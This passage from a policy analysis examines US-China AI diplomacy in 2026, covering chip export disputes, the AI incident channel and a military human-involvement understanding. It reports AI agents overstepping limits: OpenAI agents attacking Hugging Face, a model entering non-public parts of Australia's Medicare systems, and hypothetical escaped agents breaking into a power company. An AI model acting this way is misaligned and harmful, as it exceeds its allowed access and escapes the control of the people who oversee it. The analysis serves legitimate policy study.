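These precedents show that trade talks can settle a technology dispute quickly when there is something specific to give up, such as ownership of a company or a rule that a government can suspend on a given date. The exchange of safety tests is different because its value depends on what experts tell each other and whether they keep doing it. Negotiators could announce an exchange as easily as they announced the TikTok framework, but it would be much harder to know whether they had gained anything from it.

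### Chips and the quarrel with Lutnick

Chip exports were the most obvious trade issue to link to the AI talks. Under a rule published in January 2026, the Commerce Department reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. By 11 May, three days before the Beijing summit, it had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a House committee report described in the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

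11 May was the cut-off for the committee's count, and the 21 approved applications could have been decided at different times, so the date doesn't show that the approvals were a favour to Beijing before the summit. Nvidia said the review took more than half a year. The company shipped only limited quantities, and in November it said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" for H200 chips because China was trying to build its own, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he was right, H200 licences had become a poor bargaining tool, because China would not give up much for permission to buy a chip it was barely ordering. More advanced chips would have been worth more to China, but Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line" against selling those.

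In November, administration officials began to disagree publicly over access to the best chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. On 12 November Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed said it took its obligations under American export law "extremely seriously".

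The next day Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed. He said the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the Trade Representative had wanted the company on an export control list for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". Associated Press' *Bessent blames Lutnick’s U.S. Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips* (2026) called this an unusually public rebuke. (Bessent also said that Trump did not want China to have any Nvidia chips "above H100s". He probably misspoke, since Commerce had been licensing the more capable H200 and he named that chip as the limit a week later.)

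Trump's explanation of the delay is the clearest sign of linkage on the American side. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that on 16 November Trump suggested Lutnick may have held off to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump said the relationship was very good and that he understood "both sides of it". If he was right about Lutnick, the government delayed an export control to protect its relations with Beijing.

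But Trump was guessing at Lutnick's reasons, and other explanations are possible. The press had reported that Lutnick was close to Huang and had resisted tighter limits on chip sales. Commerce and the Justice Department gave a different account that night, saying that Commerce had opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and that Justice later took the lead in a criminal probe. Even on Trump's account, Lutnick was protecting the whole relationship with China, and nothing suggests he was thinking of the AI dialogue in particular.

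In this quarrel, Bessent wanted the restriction sooner, and Lutnick's department, which was in charge of export controls, had not imposed it. Running the trade talks evidently did not make Bessent oppose every restriction that might annoy Beijing. This complicates the usual picture of the two men, in which the trade negotiator would be expected to go easy on China to keep his talks alive while the export control department argued for toughness.

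### The chip rule issued on the way to Shenzhen

On the day Trump made that remark, Commerce issued new rules on remote access to chips. A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in another country. Many members of Congress saw this as a loophole, and the House had already passed a bill to close it.

The new rule requires a licence for chips in any data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units on the government's measure of processing power, roughly equivalent to 750 H200s, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the government sees a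 higher risk that someone will divert them. US-headquartered companies are exempt from this second requirement if they file monthly reports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, issued the rule but described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

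The wording may have been Commerce's way of disowning a rule it disliked. It also shows how much Bessent's role had grown. In May he said that decisions about H200s belonged to Commerce and that he knew nothing about them. By November his department was helping to write export controls while he negotiated with China on both trade and AI. This gave him more to bargain with, but made it harder to assure Beijing that export controls had nothing to do with the talks.

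The timing is hard to reconcile with a secret bargain over chips. Trump left for Asia on the day Commerce released the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives its effective date as 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. A government trying to trade access to chips for Chinese cooperation on AI would probably have held the rule back for a week.

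*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal, so it was not necessarily a negotiating tactic to put pressure on Xi. The administration had good domestic reasons to act quickly, regardless of Trump's schedule. The meeting still went ahead, so the new restriction did not stop the leaders from discussing AI.

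After the trip, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were needed on older Nvidia chips. He also played down his differences with Lutnick, saying that everyone in the administration was committed to following Trump's instructions.

### The case for linking AI and trade

Linking AI to trade gives American negotiators something to offer. They seem to have lacked this in Geneva in 2024, when Chinese officials cared mainly about export controls. A negotiator who can also discuss tariffs and sanctions may be able to find a deal that interests Beijing. He can also make threats, though the Chinese commerce ministry responded defiantly to the distillation threat.

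The trade negotiators also meet regularly. By September 2026 Bessent, Greer and He had been holding meetings for 16 months, whereas the Biden-era AI delegations held one round of talks in Geneva. The trade negotiators know each other and have other reasons to keep meeting when the AI discussion is going badly. This seems to be the strongest practical argument for using the trade channel, and it holds even if the two sides exchange no concessions.

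Trade also brings the two presidents' attention to the AI talks. According to Chen's three sources, Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed the importance of the talks and saw them as a major result to present at the September summit. That gave officials in both countries a reason to agree on something by then. Without the presidents' interest, technical talks might have gone on for years without an agreement.

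### The case against it

The most serious objection to linking the AI talks to trade is that it turns safety measures into bargaining chips. A line for reporting AI accidents should help both countries, so neither ought to need a concession in return for setting it up. Once one side expects a concession, it has a reason to pretend not to want the line, or to threaten to disconnect it during a tariff dispute. Following MacCarthy and Schonander's advice against trading concessions would avoid this.

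China has suspended useful talks over unrelated disputes before. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, it cancelled talks between military commanders and suspended cooperation on climate change. Those talks were not part of a trade negotiation, so keeping the AI talks separate from trade would not fully protect them. But tying them to tariffs would add another dispute that could interrupt them.

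A second problem is that the trade calendar is unrelated to when a dangerous model might appear or how long experts need to agree on a test. The truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the September extension gave the governments only two more months. Summit deadlines also encourage officials to produce something they can announce. Anna Ashton, a China trade analyst, expected "some show of deliverables" from the September summit because the presidents were meeting, but no breakthrough.

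The negotiators also had limited time, because the several hours planned in New York had to cover trade and minerals as well as AI. Discussing what counts as a serious AI incident could easily take that long alone. The planned working-level sessions could have given experts more time, but the ministers would still have decided which problems deserved their attention, and the expiring truce was an obvious first choice.

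The effect of combining AI and trade talks depends largely on how tightly the issues are linked. Discussing AI and tariffs at the same meeting takes some time and attention, but it brings regular contact and access to the presidents. Making an AI safety measure depend on a tariff cut is much riskier, because the measure could then fail for reasons unrelated to AI, and the two governments can get the benefits of regular meetings without such a bargain. Distillation is harder to separate from trade bargaining, since both governments already treat it as a trade dispute and neither is likely to settle it without asking for something in return.

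### Did either side exchange an AI concession for a trade one?

The September summit produced results on both AI and trade. The presidents extended the truce, China pledged to buy American coal, and the two sides agreed to recommend lower tariffs on up to $30 billion of goods in each direction through the new Board of Trade, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). They also agreed to create the channel for AI incidents.

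Announcing these things together does not show that one was traded for another. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House's account of the summit also included opposition to tolls on international waterways and a statement that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon. It would be unreasonable to infer from this list that China traded its position on tolls for a coal contract. Both governments could also want the incident channel for its own sake.

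The November meeting is better evidence against an exchange, because the two governments reached an understanding on AI without settling their main trade issues. Bessent afterwards reported an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but on trade he described only a "robust discussion". American officials had said there would be no announcements about the Board of Trade, and the two governments left the tariff cuts and the future of the truce for a fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

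One side may have made a private promise, or China may expect a reward for its cooperation in Miami. Officials rarely disclose such bargains, and the affiliates rule shows that this administration will give up a technology restriction to get something it wants badly enough. The case for an exchange would be much stronger if the Miami meeting produced a new AI agreement along with relief for Chinese AI labs or looser chip controls.

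## The September talks and what followed from them

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Two months later Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The two governments have published almost no rules for the incident channel, and China does not seem to have confirmed the military understanding. There is also no public sign that the separate AI session they planned for November took place.

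### The meeting Reuters expected

On 4 September Chen reported that the two governments were preparing talks for the middle of the month, the first of Trump's second term "devoted exclusively to AI". The report relied on two anonymous sources. A Treasury spokesperson said there were no plans for a meeting.

Sixteen days later Bessent and He Lifeng discussed both AI and trade at the same meeting. Chen's sources were right about the subject, the American lead and roughly the date, but wrong about the format. The Treasury's denial was accurate only if the spokesperson meant a meeting on AI alone. Bessent contradicted any broader denial on 16 September, when he told Axios what he expected the talks to cover.

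No official has explained the change of format. The plan may have changed, since Chen's sources cautioned that the details were not final, and the trade negotiators already had to prepare for Xi's arrival that week. Or officials may always have meant to discuss AI during the trade talks, and the sources may have described that part as a separate meeting. A late change seems a little more likely, because one of Reuters' sources had said in July that Beijing wanted technical engagement, and a session on AI alone would have suited that better.

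### New York, 20 September

Bessent and Greer met the Chinese officials on a Sunday at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Bessent called it a "very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI", according to Mueller (2026), in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*. He said the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" in May, and they discussed setting up a formal AI dialogue.

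That evening Bessent described the alert system as a US proposal. He went further in a CNBC interview after the meeting, saying that he and He Lifeng had agreed to set up a formal dialogue, including an emergency hotline for AI safety incidents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. If that account is right, the two men had settled the main AI results of the Washington summit four days before their presidents met.

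Bessent also said he wanted a common understanding with China on the risks from runaway agents, meaning AI systems that keep acting after their developers have lost control of them, and from non-state actors, including those who operate in cyberspace. Non-state actors had been his main concern in May.

Bessent blamed OpenAI's management, not the agents, for the July attack on Hugging Face. He added that the labs could slow down whenever they liked. The administration has rejected an agreed industry-wide slowdown, but Bessent evidently did not object to a company choosing to slow down on its own.

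The trade results were more concrete than those on AI. Bessent and Greer said the two sides had agreed to start operating the Board of Trade, four months after Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing. "Today those notions have become reality," Greer said, according to Sedensky. The governments were still deciding which goods should get lower tariffs, and Greer mentioned consumer and agricultural goods, energy products and medical devices. The AI dialogue had no comparable public list of matters to decide.

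China said much less about AI that day. Xinhua devoted its report to the economic talks and ended with one sentence on AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." The report did not mention an alert system or a plan for formal talks.

Four days later the Chinese commerce ministry raised the discussion's status by calling it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations. According to *商务部：中美第八轮经贸磋商达成多项共识* (Jiao and Wang, 2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that He Lifeng and Bessent had held the dialogue as the "leads" for their respective countries, a detail that appears in Chinese but not in the English report of the briefing. The wording is slightly ambiguous, because it could mean that they lead the trade consultations. Even so, it is one of the few official statements from either government that give Bessent a title in the AI talks.

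### What the presidents announced in Washington

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and held talks with Trump at the White House on the 24th. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and "not guard against each other". He also said they could continue their dialogue, prevent misuse together and keep AI under human control.

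*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House released a fact sheet on the summit late on Friday, 25 September. China published its own list the next day, which Xinhua reproduced in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI was seventh of the eight items. The table compares the Chinese list with the fact sheet as Yonhap quoted it.

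| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
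| Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |

Apart from the name of the technology, the two versions are so alike that officials almost certainly negotiated the wording together. That was an improvement on Geneva in 2024, and it gave the United States a written version of what it had agreed to, which it had lacked since May.

China does not seem to have adopted the new term, however. Trump has said that all US documents will use "super intelligence", which he prefers because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". China kept "AI" in its September list and in its account of the November summit. Perhaps Xi agreed to the term as a courtesy and Chinese officials saw no reason to adopt it.

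The Chinese list also had an item on military communication, under which the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on preventing and handling crises "as soon as possible". Neither government publicly linked this to the AI channel, although an AI incident that looked like an attack could quickly become a military crisis.

Greer told reporters that the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). Mills also quoted Trump as saying that he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was the main guardrail. Mills wrote for a small news site, but Reuters reported much the same about Trump in an article republished as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It reported that Trump said, after agreeing to the alert system, that he was reluctant to add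 guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Greer's remark was probably less damaging than it sounds. If Bessent and He had already agreed on the dialogue and the hotline on Sunday, the presidents only had to approve them on Thursday, and Greer could truthfully say that the summit itself had added nothing. Trump's position has larger consequences, because it means the American side came to the dialogue with no new domestic rules to offer and no plan to make any.

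The Associated Press also reported no major breakthroughs. In AP's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more favourable. Wang thought working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could keep the relationship stable for longer than the presidents' friendship alone could. That is a fair point if the channel survives a change of president, which the Geneva talks did not.

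George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky after the New York meeting that the notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". This was premature, since nobody outside the talks knew how the mechanism would work, so there was little to copy yet. Before the talks, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America had set a more useful standard for judging them. She expected limited results, but told Laurie Chen that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start. The governments agreed to the channel in September, but neither government's announcement included joint monitoring.

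### How the incident channel would work

For an alert system to work, someone has to notice that a model has done something dangerous and tell the government. Officials then have to decide that the incident is serious and warn their counterparts, who have to know what to do with the warning. Bessent and the two governments have said little about any of these steps except the warning.

| Question | What officials have said | What they have not disclosed |
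|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | Serious ones. The US proposal covered incidents that could affect national security | A definition or threshold |
| Whose models? | Each government reports on its own country's models | What happens when someone abroad is running an open-weight model |
| Who sends and receives alerts? | The two governments, directly | The offices or officials responsible |
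| How quickly? | Promptly | A deadline |
| What must an alert contain? | Nothing | The minimum information |
| What must happen next? | Nothing | Any duty to investigate, stop the model or report back |
| What if a government stays silent? | Nothing | Any consequence |

Berkowitz pointed out on 26 September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. On 17 November EconoTimes still found no public information about the threshold for using it, who would staff it or how officials would respond to an alert. Officials may have settled some of these questions privately. Governments might reasonably keep a contact's name or telephone number secret, but they have less reason to hide the definition of an incident, because the companies that build the models would need to know it.

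#### Deciding what counts

The threshold in the American proposal could be difficult to apply. Most people would call the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face serious, but Washington would have had to tell Beijing about it only if it could affect national security. An attack on a private AI company may or may not meet that test.

In the other incident, in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. A broad threshold would require the United States to tell Beijing about an embarrassing accident in an ally's health system, but under a narrow one China might learn from the news that an American model had got into government systems abroad.

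Open-weight models create a different problem. Bessent said each government should be able to report a serious incident involving "its" models. But if a criminal in a third country downloaded a Chinese model, removed its safeguards and used it against an American bank, the developer and the Chinese government might not know about the attack. The Americans would find out first, so the report would have to come from them. A channel that covered only each country's own models would miss the danger from non-state actors that Bessent had emphasised in May.

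#### Making a warning believable

In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that one country might mistake a technical accident for an attack. He argues that the two governments have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese defenders would see an intrusion from the United States and might suspect a deliberate operation. Washington could calm things down by saying it was an accident, but a government that had launched a real attack could say the same. To be believed, the Americans would probably need to explain which model was responsible, how it escaped and how to recognise its activity, and a company or an intelligence agency might want to keep much of that secret.

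Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested that cooperation could begin with sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust could get in the way. This seems a sensible start, but the main benefit of regular exchanges would be that officials get to know each other before an emergency. Handling an emergency would probably require them to disclose more than Chan's first step allows.

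Berkowitz considers the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents a better model for the channel than the "red telephone" to which some people compared it. Under the agreement, each country had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. The agreement therefore specified both what would trigger a warning and what the sender had to do next. However, a nuclear detonation is much easier to define than loss of control of an AI model.

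#### Who would answer

Neither government has said which office will run its end of the line. The choice of Bessent and He Lifeng to lead the talks does not settle this, because officials that senior would not staff the line themselves. If alerts went to the Treasury, its staff would probably have to call CAISI or the National Security Agency to find out what a warning meant. If they went to a technical agency, its staff would need to get permission, possibly in the middle of the night, before telling a foreign government about an American company's accident.

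The US government also has to hear about an incident before it can report one. Its testing scheme is voluntary, and Trump does not want to add rules. In late August, OpenAI and outside researchers were still disclosing details of the July attack on Hugging Face. If the government learned of such an incident weeks later, it could not notify Beijing promptly, even with a good telephone line. Trump's reluctance to regulate therefore weakens the channel, even though the channel puts no limits on American companies.

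#### What China wants from the channel

Yuyuantantian, the account affiliated with Chinese state television, gave the most detailed public list of what remained to be settled. It said that someone involved in the talks on the Chinese side had blamed the lack of detail in September on a shortage of time. It also said that the two governments planned to take up specific problems in November. According to the account, they should first agree on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what to do if a government fails to comply.

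The account also called for more countries to have a voice in the discussion. It quoted California state senator Jerry McNerney, who thought his state could try cooperation first because the federal government might move slowly.

Deadlines and consequences would make the channel more useful, and it is encouraging that someone close to the Chinese government was asking for them in public. But the account's demands don't reliably predict what Beijing will insist on, since He Lifeng went to New York despite the conditions the account had set for talks in August.

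The channel does not appear to have opened yet. Bessent said in his speech on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it, and neither government seems to have announced since then that it is working. Ten days after the speech, he told CNBC that hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Such attacks would be an obvious subject for the channel, but Reuters' report of the interview does not mention the United States sending or receiving a warning.

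### Shenzhen and the military understanding

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Ng described a friendly meeting, with hand-holding and a brief hug, that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The main news about AI came the next day, when Bessent, back from China, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

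Bessent put the agreement in three ways during the interview, according to AsiaOne:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- A human has to be involved before either country launches a "major military operation".

These are three different rules. The first covers every military decision an AI system makes, however small. The second and third cover only major actions, and the third applies only when an operation starts. If a commander ordered an attack and sent a hundred drones that then chose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the third rule because a human launched it. It would break the first because the drones made decisions that no human took part in. Under the second, the answer would depend on whether each drone's strike counted as a major action in itself.

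It would be unfair to read Bessent's words in a television interview as closely as the text of a treaty, and he may have thought he was repeating himself. There seems to be no published text showing which version the presidents agreed to. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

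#### Comparison with Lima

In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording covers a single decision, although it is the one with the worst possible consequences. Shenzhen covers far more, since even the narrowest of Bessent's versions includes conventional operations.

Bessent's wording sets a lower standard, however, because he spoke of humans being *involved*, while the presidents in Lima spoke of human *control*. An officer who has ten seconds to approve an AI system's list of targets is involved in the decision but probably doesn't control it, since he may have no time to check the list and no information except what the system gives him. The presidents may have meant that a human should be able to understand and reject what the AI recommends, but Bessent's wording doesn't require that.

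Keeping the Shenzhen understanding would also require giving up more. A nuclear power gives up little by promising that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but waiting for a person's approval could be a real disadvantage in a fight between drones, or when a ship is defending itself against incoming missiles. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". This is hard to accept for the broad version, since a military that let its weapons act alone could react faster than one that kept the promise. It is more plausible for the launch of a major operation, where a few minutes for a human decision would usually matter less.

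Neither promise would be easy to verify. One country cannot tell from outside whether an officer or a computer approved a strike by the other. With conventional weapons, there would also be thousands of such decisions to check.

#### What China said about Shenzhen

The Chinese account of the meeting does not confirm a military agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua did not mention military decisions or the incident channel, and it attributed the statement on AI to Xi alone.

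Xi's November remark is poor evidence of a new military agreement, though it could be read as a general version of what Bessent described. Xi had used nearly the same words in Washington on 24 September, when he said that "AI must be kept under human control", and nobody reported a military agreement then.

Xinhua's silence doesn't show that Bessent was wrong either. The Chinese report was short, and Beijing may prefer to handle military matters through its armed forces. Bessent had also just returned from the trip and was describing on the record what both presidents had said, an account Chinese officials could easily have denied. Most likely, Trump and Xi agreed in conversation on some general principle, and Bessent gave it more detail than they had. If the Chinese government confirmed his broadest version, that would be a much bigger step than the Lima statement, which is narrower but,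 for now, better established.

### Whether a separate AI session took place

The plan in September was for officials to discuss AI again in November. Bessent told CNBC that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and communication during incidents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. AP also described an AI-specific dialogue scheduled for November. But Yonhap wrote that the White House's reference to the next exchange appeared to mean the presidents' own meeting. Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting would "advance" the dialogue.

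Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes noted that the governments had not announced a separate date for the AI exchange. Afterwards, neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview mentioned officials holding a session on AI. On 24 November, Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, with a picture caption that still said the next dialogue was set for November and did not indicate that it had taken place. The caption is weak evidence, since an editor may have copied it from an older story.

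All this makes it fairly likely that no formal AI session took place in Shenzhen, or at least none that either government wanted to publicise. Officials could have met quietly during the summit, as they apparently did in the spring while preparing the talks. Nobody has named a chair for a November session. China named Bessent and He Lifeng as the leads in September, so they would be the obvious choices, but that does not show that they met.

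The governments could also say that the presidents' conversation was the exchange they had promised. That would meet the American deadline of "by November", and the Chinese one too if a few minutes of conversation between the presidents counts as a dialogue. But the presidents would not have done the work Yuyuantantian expected in November, such as agreeing on definitions and deadlines for alerts. The AI-only meeting Reuters had expected in early September would also still not have happened, at least publicly, by the start of December.

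### What is left for Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting at his golf club near Miami. According to AsiaOne, they will still have to address the tariff cuts under the Board of Trade and the future of the trade truce. The truce, extended in September, expires in about 10 January, so the summit may be the presidents' last chance to deal with it in person. Bessent said he was approaching the summit with "a very realistic point of view".

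Neither government seems to have announced any AI agenda items for Miami. The simplest useful result would be a short public text on the military understanding, with wording agreed by both countries. The presidents could also name the offices that will run the incident channel. Neither step would require a new US law or slow down any company, so Trump's objection to guardrails should not prevent either one.

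Abiri wants the dialogue to go further and discuss what developers should be required to do before they release a system. That overlaps with Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods, but Bessent expects the two sides to share best practices, which companies could ignore, and Trump has shown no interest in making them compulsory. A discussion of binding rules for developers is therefore unlikely in Miami, particularly since the presidents also have to decide there what happens to their tariffs in January.
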